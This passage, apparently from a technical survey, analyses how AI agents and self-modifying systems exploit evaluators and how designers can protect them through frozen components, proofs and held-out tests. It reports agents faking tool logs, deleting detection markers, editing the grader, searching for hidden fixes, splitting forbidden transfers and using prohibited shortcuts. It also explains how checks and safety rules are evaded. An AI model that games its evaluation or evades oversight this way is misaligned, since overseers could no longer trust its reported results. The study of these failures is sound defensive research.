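The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 that could be removed, so at least two measures must prevent some of the same exploits. No measure alone removed even half of the exploits, and write-protecting the grader's files is only one part of the most effective measure.

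Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after. Hiding tests in *ImpossibleBench* did reduce performance, because honest agents use tests to learn what the program should do. They have no use for a file of precomputed answers, so removing it doesn't hinder them.

Harder versions of the tasks had the opposite effect. They had larger files and tighter limits but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. Neither of the last two increases is significant on its own, but no model's rate fell. Exploits also became much more common in sequences of five steps, where agents first meet a step whose result they can't check themselves.

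Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more violations on impossible versions of easier tasks. The two findings are compatible because difficulty makes a shortcut more attractive when a task has an honest solution, but when it has no honest solution, difficulty mainly makes it harder to find a shortcut that works.

The benchmark's lower exploit rates should be read with caution. Ten instances of a six-step task give 60 scored steps, so one exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.3% for one model on one kind of task. The 13 models' main rates average about 4.6%, not the 6.5% given in the hardening comparison, which probably covers a different set of runs. The large drop after hardening is more credible than any ranking of models with similar rates.

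### Agents that search for an answer that isn't there

Hardening can stop an exploit from succeeding without stopping agents from trying it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested this in November 2026 with nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Public versions of such projects usually contain the real fix in their later history, so Gui removed that history, blocked the network, and gave the agents read-only access to the code. The agents had to propose a fix and could not look up the real one.

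Eight of the models searched anyway. Gui groups the searches into three kinds: looking for later versions through ordinary project records, examining the storage beneath those records, and searching the rest of the computer. Agents usually made an honest attempt first and searched when they got stuck. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the project's stored data. It tried all three kinds of search, then settled for its own solution.

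The models differed a lot in how often they searched. On the ten tasks from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine. Kimi K2.7 searched on only one, which involved a problem with installed software, so looking around the computer was reasonable. Claude Opus 4.8 was the ninth model, and its only recorded search across all 20 tasks was on the same task. Some of the other searches that Gui counts, such as listing installed libraries, could also be ordinary engineering, although many agents gave other reasons for searching.

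Opus 4.8's near-perfect record doesn't hold in every environment. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, describes a run in which Opus 4.8 had internet access. The model looked up the accepted fix to find which files to change, then reproduced the fix. A designer who had seen only Gui's results might have given this model unrestricted internet access.

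Explicit rules don't stop such attempts either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests that had clear rules and an intended path to each solution. Five 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic used prohibited actions or other shortcuts in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of their runs.

### A transfer limit with a ban on splitting

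One experiment closely resembles the invented payment example. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The bank's rules also banned splitting a payment to avoid the limit. They compared models that could only write answers with models that could make transfers. They tested the transfers in two versions of the bank, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that recorded them but let them through.

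The experiments used Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. When the models could make transfers, Llama made or attempted a forbidden one in 63% of ordinary cases, and Mistral in none. When the request described the payment as an internal adjustment, the rates rose to 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. When the models could not make transfers, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but Mistral did in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request.

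These rates combine single transfers above the limit with any split ones. The only evidence of splitting is one example, in which a user asked for a $2,000 transfer as an internal correction. The model refused when it had no tools. It made two $1,000 transfers in the bank that let violations through, but tried a single $2,000 transfer, which failed, in the bank that blocked them.

The example shows that a model may split a payment despite a rule against it, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that a model will split a payment because the bank blocked a larger transfer, since the split occurred in the bank that would have allowed a $2,000 transfer. It is unclear why the model's first transfer differed between the two banks, since Yu, Carroll and Bentley gave it the same information in both and turned off random sampling.

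A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, also split a forbidden step into allowed ones in a customer-service test. The airline didn't allow changes to basic-economy tickets, so the expected response was a refusal. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), the model upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed for the new ticket. Anthropic called the solution legitimate, though it was scored as a failure.

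Anthropic later tried a policy that ruled out any way of making a change, not just the direct one. According to the company's report, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model then stopped using the loophole. This is encouraging evidence for forbidding an effect instead of a single step. But the upgrade and the flight change are both still possible, so the result depends on the model following the new wording. The airline could block the loophole by having its booking system reject flight changes on any ticket originally sold as basic economy.

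## Protecting the evaluator: experiments with self-modifying agents

The agents in the previous section started each task afresh, so an exploit that worked on one task didn't affect how they handled the next. A self-modifying agent keeps changes to its own code that raise its score. If one of those changes exploits the evaluator, later versions built on it can inherit the exploit.

### An archive of agents

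Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine may change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. This system tests each change instead. It has four parts:

- An archive stores agent programs. At first it holds a single agent, which can run commands and overwrite whole files.
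- A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes and writes the edits.
- An evaluator runs each new agent on coding tasks.
- A selection rule picks the stored agent that will modify itself next.

The selection rule favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen. The system uses the chosen agent's evaluation logs to pick a new feature, which the agent adds to a copy of its own code. The evaluator then tests each new agent on a few tasks and tests the promising ones on larger sets. The system discards agents that no longer run or can no longer edit code.

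After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights stayed fixed, and the gains came from better tools and workflows, such as tools for editing part of a file or a workflow that makes several attempts and chooses the best.

An archive can also spread an exploit. Suppose it holds nine agents that score 0.5 and one that scores 2.0 by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. If each agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score, the cheating agent would be the next parent with probability 2.0 / (9 × 0.5 + 2.0), or about 31%, compared with about 8% for each of the others.

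### What three systems leave frozen

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns evaluation results into an instruction about what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made this procedure editable too. Each program combines a *task agent*, which does the work, with a *meta agent*, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left.

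*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, the *evolver*, to edit a harness and another model to do the tasks with that harness. The evolver has its own harness, which it can't edit, so improving the first harness doesn't make the evolver a better editor.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Evo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow of the agent that does the tasks | Editable | Editable | Editable |
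| Procedure for making modifications | Partly editable: the agent's coding tools can change, but the step that writes its instructions can't | Editable | Frozen |
| Language model | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Tasks and scoring | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Archive and choice of parents | Frozen | Frozen in the main experiments | No archive: the evolver keeps revising one harness |

Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents only in preliminary experiments. They kept it fixed in the main experiments to isolate the effects of the agents' other changes. Safety is another reason to freeze the rule, because an agent that could edit it could have more descendants without getting a better score, even if the evaluator were protected.

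Evo-Bench gives the evolver scores, transcripts and feedback from 160 tasks, then scores its final harness on 448 held-out tasks. The best evolver, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a human-built harness. Most of the gain came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. On office tasks it rose only from 38.4 to 41.6.

Huang and colleagues also report the best score so far on the visible tasks, averaged over the rounds. This average was 50.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its best visible score was at least 3.8 points above its held-out score. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was at least 5.6 points. These gaps could arise without cheating, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high and the evolvers sometimes made a good harness worse in later rounds. Still, a designer who saw only the visible scores would have overestimated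 these harnesses.

### A detector that depended on the agent's own logs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked tool use when its context became very long. In one example, it wrote out a command for running a project's tests and a report that all six had passed in 0.001 seconds, without running anything. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later treated a fake log like this as real and concluded that its code had passed the tests.

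Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, an agent earned one point if its logs contained no detected fake tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

To detect faked tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated earlier tool calls in plain text would copy the markers too, so a checking function searched the model's text for them. The agents couldn't see the checking functions while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see these functions. But the lines that wrote the markers were in the agent's own editable code, protected only by an instruction not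 to change them.

One agent scored 1.67, consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its lineage had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented tool call from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial but genuine solution.

Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It replaced the lines that wrote the markers with lines that recorded the same facts (the tool's name, input and result) under ordinary labels. A comment in the new code described this as a structured format that replaced the text markers. The model could still invent tool calls, but it had no markers left to copy, so the checking function found nothing.

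This agent got around the frozen constraint by changing the checking function's input and leaving the function itself unchanged, as in the input tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe. The agent disobeyed the instruction about the markers, but nothing enforced that instruction, so the marker code was part of the search space S, not the frozen part F.

A designer could move the logging into F, as required by Shah and Kathrotia's rule that a harness must never control its own logs. If the software that executes the tools kept the log, no edit to the agent could remove a real tool call from it. But the checker would still have to recognize invented calls in the model's text, and an agent could evade it by changing how those calls look.

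Hiding the checking function didn't prevent the exploit, because a search can keep a change based only on the higher score it produces. For the same reason, the exploit doesn't show that the model meant to cheat. The change may have been an attempt to tidy the log.

The researchers noticed the problem because the archive records every code change. Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect and calls for more work on preventing such attempts. A perfect score after two edits is also obviously suspicious. A change that hid only a tenth of the invented calls would have raised the score less and attracted less attention.

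### A perfect score for insecure code

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu and colleagues protected their evaluator much more thoroughly. Some of their experiments used SecRepoBench, in which an agent fills in missing code in a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a known attack checks whether it is secure. The search used 30 of these tasks, and before any evolution the harness produced working, secure code on 46.7% of them.

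The search could rewrite any file in the harness. Files that affected scoring had three protections:

- Each evaluation ran in a fresh container with no network connection and with limits on computing time and memory.
- The container never held the reference solutions or the held-out tasks.
- The system saved copies of the evaluator, task definitions and tests before every edit and restored them afterward.

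In one variant of the experiment, the model that proposed edits could also read the grader's raw error messages. The system accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. This search reached 100% on both function and security, but when Yu and colleagues read the winning harness's output, they found that the code wasn't secure.

They also ran a search without the containers or the restored files. The agent promptly edited the evaluator, evaluate.py, and the run's reported score was 100% on every measure.

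| | Protected run | Unprotected run |
|---|---|---|
| Could an edit to the evaluator survive? | No | Yes |
| What produced the perfect score | Insecure code that passed every check | An edited evaluator |
| Reported function and security | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

The protections therefore stopped the search from rewriting its own scores, as intended, but they didn't prevent insecure code that passed the tests. A designer who looked only at the scores couldn't have told the two runs apart.

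Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks that the search was trying to improve on. Their main method uses a stricter rule. It keeps several harnesses, each with its own weights for function and security. For a harness with function and security scores f₁ and f₂, it calculates

the larger of λ₁ × (z₁ − f₁) and λ₂ × (z₂ − f₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the best scores that any harness has reached so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. A new harness replaces an old one only if this number is smaller.

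Suppose the best scores so far are 80 for function and 80 for security, and the weights are equal. The old harness scores 70 and 60, so its larger shortfall is 20. A new one scores 80 and 50, so its larger shortfall is 30, and the stricter rule rejects it. The rule in the failed experiment would accept it, because the function score rose.

But the stricter rule would also have accepted the harness that scored 100 and 100, because its shortfall is zero. No rule based only on these scores can reject a harness with perfect ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own rule and recommend checking security on held-out tasks.

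The search differed from their main method both in its acceptance rule and in being able to read raw error messages, which may have shown it how to satisfy the checks. The checks were evidently too weak, since insecure code passed them. Held-out tasks would expose a trick that depends on the original 30 tasks, but they might miss one that works against any security test of this kind, because the new tasks would have the same weakness.

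### Results on held-out tasks

Yu and colleagues don't report a held-out score for the harness with the perfect result. For other methods, the table shows how often the code was both working and secure on 60 held-out tasks, 30 with types of crash that appeared during the search and 30 with types that didn't.

| Harness | Tasks used in the search | Held-out tasks, familiar crash types | Held-out tasks, new crash types |
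|---|---|---|---|
| Before evolution | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness, main method | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Variant with the perfect score | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fall from 36.7% to 33.3% is a difference of one task out of 30, so it could easily be noise. Its lack of improvement on new crash types is more informative. On security alone, it gained 20 points on the search tasks and none on tasks with new crash types, while the main method gained 36.6 and 20 points respectively.

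Reading the code explained some of this. Several agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine runs had built facts about the search tasks into their programs. One assumed that every bug was a read past the end of a block of memory, reached through the code that decodes text. Another listed repairs that made sense only if the bug was a write past the end. These agents hadn't changed the evaluator, and their repairs were often right on the 30 tasks.

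The same method did better in its designers' own tests. The best agent from Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, which was not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Better editing tools help with almost any program, unlike a guess about the type of crash, which helps only with similar bugs. The difference may depend partly on how much the search tasks have in common.

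### Safeguards inside the editable part

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that any safeguard an agent can edit becomes something for the search to optimize. They write one step of self-modification as

Wₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(Wₜ, φₜ, rₜ),

where Wₜ is the agent's whole design at step t, φₜ is its score, rₜ is the raw feedback, and Aₜ is the procedure that makes the changes. In a fully self-modifying system, Aₜ is also part of Wₜ, so the procedure can change itself. A safety filter in Wₜ has no special status. The search can rewrite it like any other code.

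Suppose an agent can solve 60 of 100 tasks, but its safety filter wrongly blocks three of the solutions. The agent scores 57 and a version without the filter scores 60, so the selection rule favors the version without it. A random edit that disables the filter would have the same advantage as a deliberate one, so no model has to decide to evade it.

Lin and colleagues also describe a slower process. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful actions, and a reviewer approves any new version that stops at most 2 percentage points fewer than its parent. After 20 versions, the filter could stop only 50%, even though the reviewer approved every change. The reviewer would prevent this by also comparing each version with the original.

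The argument applies only when the safeguard lowers the score. If a filter makes no difference to the score, the search might still remove it by accident but won't favor versions without it. If a safeguard helps with the task, the search will tend to keep it, so a test that catches an agent's own bugs could survive.

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that fits this account. The optimizer rewrites a prompt section by section, and a designer can freeze any section by allowing only its original text. The task was to rate the sentiment of short texts. The prompt contained seven rules, one of which required the model to escalate any text that mentioned "film" or "movie". About 26% of the texts did. The score counted only correct ratings, so obeying this rule lowered it.

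Acharya and colleagues compared a frozen version of the rules with three editable ones, including one where the prompt told the optimizer not to edit the rules. All three editable versions scored about 10 points higher than the frozen version on the sentiment task, and about 17 points lower on a measure that also counted obeying the rules. The optimizer dropped the rules that lowered its score and left the other kinds alone. The instruction not to edit didn't protect the rules it dropped, just as a similar instruction didn't protect the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

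The experiment used one task and one model, with three repetitions. The results support the idea that an optimizer removes a safeguard because it lowers the score, but they give no reason to expect an optimizer to attack every rule it can edit.

Harmony Harness has a safeguard that is partly inside the editable code. The harness includes tests of its own basic functions, and the search can edit them. Yu and colleagues recognized that the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it, so a frozen program checks that every named test in the parent still exists in the new version. This prevents deletion, but a search might still keep a test's name and change the code it runs.

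Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe when the designer keeps control of the outer loop, which runs the evaluations and decides what to keep. The designer has this control in all three systems in the first table, at least in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a stronger version of this control, in which an unmodifiable part of the system evaluates the rest and can halt it.

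### What an outside safeguard leaves open

A safeguard that the agent can't edit may still fail if it depends on information from the agent or checks too little, as the missing markers and the insecure code show.

A frozen rule can also lose its effect without changing. In the *SPLICE* experiment, the frozen rules kept their exact wording in every prompt, and the optimizer changed only the text around them. Those changes reduced the model's compliance with the rules from 96.5% to 66.8%. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior still needs to be tested when a section is frozen. They don't yet know which changes to the surrounding text weaken a rule.

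A prompt is especially vulnerable to this because a language model reads it as a whole. A separate program that escalates every text containing "film" or "movie" would work the same way regardless of the rest of the prompt, as long as every text reached it unaltered.

Some outside safeguards look for suspicious changes. Harmony Harness includes a language model that reads the edits to each new harness and estimates the risk that they fit only the search tasks. Yu and colleagues don't show this model the failures that led to the edits, because they found that a model that sees a real failure can justify almost any change that addresses it, and ends up accepting everything.

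To find out what this judge can detect, Yu and colleagues designed a test in which they add known shortcuts to real harnesses. The shortcuts range from obvious ones, such as a special case for one task's identification number, to subtler ones, such as disabling the parts of a program that the test attack can reach. The test also includes edits that look suspicious but are useful in general, since a judge that rejects those would hold back the search. They acknowledge that the test covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of.

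Reading edits can also fail when the reviewer doesn't know what data the evaluator needs. The change that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine looked like ordinary tidying. To see the problem, a reviewer would have had to know that the hidden checking function needed those markers. Someone who knows how the evaluator works should therefore review any change to the data it reads.

Harmony Harness also restricts each edit to folders the system chooses beforehand, and it reverses any change elsewhere. The software that writes the files enforces this limit, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The Darwin Gödel Machine could have protected its marker code the same way. That would have blocked the edit that removed the markers, though the agent might have found another way to keep them out of the log.

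### The price of freezing

Acharya and colleagues give an upper bound on how much score a designer loses by freezing sections of a prompt:

loss ≤ (1/γ) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ).

The loss is how much freezing k sections lowers the best possible score. Each g is the most that rewriting one of the frozen sections alone could add to the original prompt's score. The *submodularity ratio*, γ, measures how far the gains from separate changes account for the gain from making them together. It gets closer to 0 as the sections depend more on one another.

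Suppose a designer freezes two sections, where rewriting only the first could add 1 point and rewriting only the second could add 2. Freezing both gives up at most 3 points if γ is 1, but could give up as many as 12 if γ is 0.25.

The bound requires γ to be greater than 0. Suppose neither of two frozen sections helps when rewritten alone, but rewriting both adds 20 points, perhaps because one describes a tool and the other the format the tool accepts. Both values of g are 0, yet freezing the sections prevents a 20-point gain. Here γ is 0, so the bound doesn't apply. The bound also assumes that the sections stay in their original order and that rewriting a frozen section helps no more after other sections have improved than it did at the start.

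A designer could estimate each g by trying many rewrites of one section at a time. But Acharya and colleagues have no method for estimating γ on a real task, so the formula shows when freezing should have little downside without giving designers a reliable figure.

Even an exact figure for how much the freeze lowers the score wouldn't show whether the freeze constrains the optimizer. The treasurer's $1,000 limit lowers the payment program's score only when the program can't get around it by splitting large invoices for free.

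| Loss from freezing | If the excluded behavior stops | If the excluded behavior continues |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The behavior contributed little to the score | The optimizer may have found an equivalent route |
| Large | The behavior raised the score, or the freeze also excluded useful designs | The freeze excluded useful designs, or only some forms of the behavior |

The frozen rules in the *SPLICE* experiment belong in the lower right cell. Freezing them lowered the score on the sentiment task by about 10 points, but the model still broke them about a third of the time. These violations may have made the drop smaller. If a rule lowers the score by 15 points when a model always follows it, and each violation recovers an equal share of those points, a model that follows it two-thirds of the time loses only 10.

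The loss is also measured only in the score that the optimizer receives, which may leave out what a safety rule protects. In the experiment, freezing looked like a mistake when judged only by correct sentiment ratings, but like a clear improvement when judged also by whether the model obeyed the rules.

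## Accepting a modification: proofs and held-out tests

When a search produces a new version of a system, the designer needs a criterion for whether it replaces the old one. The systems in the previous section relied mainly on scores. A designer can also require a proof that the new version obeys a rule, no failures on tasks that weren't used in the search, or a reviewer's approval.

Suppose the treasurer has to decide whether to accept a new payment program. A proof could show that the program follows a rule on every invoice it might receive, but she has to state the rule exactly, and somebody has to find the proof. She can test the program without knowing how it works, but the test covers only the invoices she tries. A reviewer may notice a problem that nobody thought to write down, or may miss it.

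### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of its initial code works on the task, while another searches for new code and a proof that using it would be useful. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function.

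The machine runs the new code when it has proved that

utility of switching now > utility of keeping the present code and searching further.

Suppose a rewrite would bring the machine's expected utility to 100, but keeping the present code would bring it to 110 because that code would probably find a better rewrite tomorrow. The inequality is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it, and the machine waits. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for any alternative.

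The designer leaves almost everything open to rewriting, including the proof searcher and even the code that checks proofs. This is allowed because a rewrite must first be proved useful, and that proof has to account for everything the new code will do.

This protects only what the utility function measures. If the function counts settled invoices and ignores unapproved payments, the machine may prove that deleting the $1,000 rule is useful, and then delete it. To enforce the rule, the designer would have to require proof of a different theorem, such as "the new version never pays a supplier more than $1,000 in a day without approval."

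The machine must also pass up every improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber argues that some useful improvements are easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a routine that the machine uses constantly is clearly worth the moment it takes to rewrite it. He adds that Rice's theorem doesn't limit the machine to trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine faces a limited number of events. But Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the required model and proof are difficult to obtain for complex learning systems. The treasurer has the same problem, because she has no axioms that predict what suppliers will send her.

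### The Löbian obstacle

A system that acts only on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that reasons the way it does. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. An untrusted *suggester* proposes an action, with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default such as doing nothing. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof fails. Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the verifier accepts proofs. The agent is considering a successor with a better suggester and the same verifier.

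1. The agent may switch only if T proves that the successor will do at least as well as the default.
2. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because they depend on observations that nobody has made yet. It needs a general argument.
3. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will depart from the default only when T proves the action good enough.
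4. To conclude that the action really is good enough, the agent needs T to prove, for every possible action, "if T proves that this action is good enough, then it is."
5. Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ.
6. So T can supply step 4 only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default. That would make the default the worst possible choice, which a sensible designer would never have picked.

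The agent therefore has to reject the successor, even though the designer would accept it by the same reasoning that justified building the first agent.

A special case shows why step 5 holds. If φ is "0 = 1", the statement becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1," which amounts to saying that T is consistent. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

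Adding an axiom that whatever T proves is true would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. So it waits, and because it reasons the same way at every later moment, it never presses the button.

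Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. Relying on the limited memory of real computers may not be enough, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

Another option is to let each version trust only a weaker system. A designer can start with a system T₀, build T₁ by adding the axiom that T₀ is trustworthy, then build T₂ from T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the latest agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

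Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, but only about claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t." Many of the safety properties that Schneider's monitors enforce have this form, so the restriction may matter less for a designer who only wants to rule out a specific event.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) follow Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the world doesn't reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. One proof also assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable." Using probabilities doesn't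 remove every problem, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox.

For most designers, a simpler answer is to keep the verifier in the frozen part F. People have already decided to trust the verifier, so no version of the system has to prove that it is trustworthy, and each new version needs only a proof about its own code. The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the verifier, so a person should make that decision.

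### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1996 as a way for an operating system to run programs from untrusted suppliers. The operating system derives a formula from each program. If the formula is true, the program is guaranteed to obey the operating system's rule. The system runs the program only if the supplier has attached a valid proof of the formula.

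Suppose the rule is that a supplier's total for the day never exceeds $1,000, and a new version contains the instruction "if total + amount ≤ 1,000, pay the amount and add it to the total." The formula is then

for every total and amount, if total + amount ≤ 1,000, then total + amount ≤ 1,000,

which is obviously true. If the search deletes the "if," the formula becomes

for every total and amount, total + amount ≤ 1,000.

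This is false when both are 600, so it has no valid proof. The old proof doesn't help, because it proves a different formula.

The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, so the checker can be small and fixed. The check is the same whether the program came from a careful engineer, a random search or an attacker. Proof-carrying code needs a new proof for each version, unlike an unrealizability proof, which covers every program in a language at once. But proof-carrying code lets the optimizer write in a much richer language, as long as it can prove that each program obeys the rule.

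The designer still has to trust the rule, the checker and the software that derives the formula.

### Proving that a faster program gives the same answers

Until recently, the work of writing proofs limited this approach to a few critical programs. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, gave that work to AI agents. They used 189 small functions written in Lean, a language in which a programmer can both run a program and prove theorems about it. For each function f, an agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) could write any replacement f′, but it also had to prove that

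f(x) = f′(x) for every valid input x.

The agents produced faster replacements with valid proofs for 156 of the 189 functions. The median speedup across all 189 was about 1.12 times, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The largest gains came from replacing a repeated sum with a formula, such as computing 1 + 2 + … + n as n(n + 1)/2. Another rewrite ran more than 4,000 times faster because it stored intermediate results in a table instead of exploring every combination.

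An agent could also try to get a worthless proof accepted, so Ye and colleagues insert each submission into a fresh copy of the original code and check several things:

- The original function is unchanged, byte for byte.
- The proof uses only three standard axioms and no placeholders for missing steps.
- The program that will run is the one the proof describes.
- Lean's *kernel*, its small central proof checker, has checked every step of the proof.

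They also reject any new definition that changes what "equal" means. This blocks the method GPT-5 used in *ImpossibleBench*, where it passed a test with an object that counted as equal to any text.

Here the designer wants every permitted design to reproduce the original's behavior, so equivalence is not a danger as it is with a ban. The proof rules out the entire excluded set B, which contains any answer that differs from the original's, so the agent can safely change the structure to any extent.

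An equality proof also rules out any change that improves the answers. A new harness that solves more tasks must sometimes answer differently from the old one, so it can't pass this check. The check suits a part that already behaves correctly and only needs to use fewer resources.

The proof covers return values. It doesn't show that the replacement is faster or uses less memory, so Ye and colleagues had to measure speed separately. It also doesn't cover files or network connections, and it assumes that the compiler and the rest of the software that runs the program work correctly.

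Timing can matter for security. Suppose a function compares a typed password with the stored one and always examines every character. A faster version stops at the first wrong character. Both always give the same answer, so the proof that they are equivalent succeeds. But the faster version takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can guess an eight-letter password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 tries instead of about 209 billion.

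A rewrite proved equal to the original also keeps the original's errors. If the payment program splits large invoices, the rewrite will split them too. Ye and colleagues used agents to translate 40 existing programs into Lean, and the translations passed about 88% of the hidden tests that the original programs passed. A proof that a rewrite equals the translation would not reveal the failures on the remaining 12%.

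Moving to a language that supports proofs can also make programs slower. In 17 of the translated programs, the agents' proved rewrites sped up 47 of 51 workloads, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12%. But the optimized Lean programs still took almost seven times as long as the originals on average.

### How many clean runs are enough?

For many rules, nobody can write a suitable theorem. For example, the treasurer may want the program to misread fewer than 1% of invoices, but the error rate depends on what suppliers send. She can test the program on held-out invoices instead.

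Suppose the program fails on a share p of invoices, and she picks n invoices independently at random. The probability that it gets them all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p is 1%, the probability of 299 clean runs is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So after 299 runs without a failure, she can reject, at 95% confidence, the hypothesis that the program fails on 1% or more of invoices. A program that bad would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that her program is good also depends on how many bad programs the search produces, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

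| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If one of the runs fails, she needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1% limit at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs, so tests become impractical for very rare failures. A program that pays the wrong account on one invoice in 10,000 would pass 299 runs about 97% of the time.

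The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones the program will process in use. If suppliers learn that a certain layout confuses the program, they may start sending more invoices with that layout. Another assumption is that the test detects failures. The insecure code in the *Harmony Harness* experiment would have passed the same flawed security test however many times it was run.

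### Testing many candidates

The figure of 299 applies to a single program chosen before the test, but an optimizer may submit many. Suppose it submits 20 candidates, each of which fails on 1% of invoices, and the treasurer tests each on 299 new invoices. Each candidate has just under a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. With 100 candidates, it is over 99%.

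She can correct for this by making each test stricter. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 candidates, each bad candidate may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing, which requires 597 clean runs. Doubling the length of the test is therefore enough for 20 attempts.

Collecting and checking new invoices takes a lot of work, so she may want to use the same 597 for every candidate. This is safe if the search receives only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Every result before that is "fail", so the search would have submitted the same candidates whichever invoices she had picked. If the search also receives a list of which invoices failed, the guarantee no longer holds. When a candidate fails on six of the 597, the search can add a special case for each of the six, and the revised candidate can pass the test while still failing on 1% of all other invoices.

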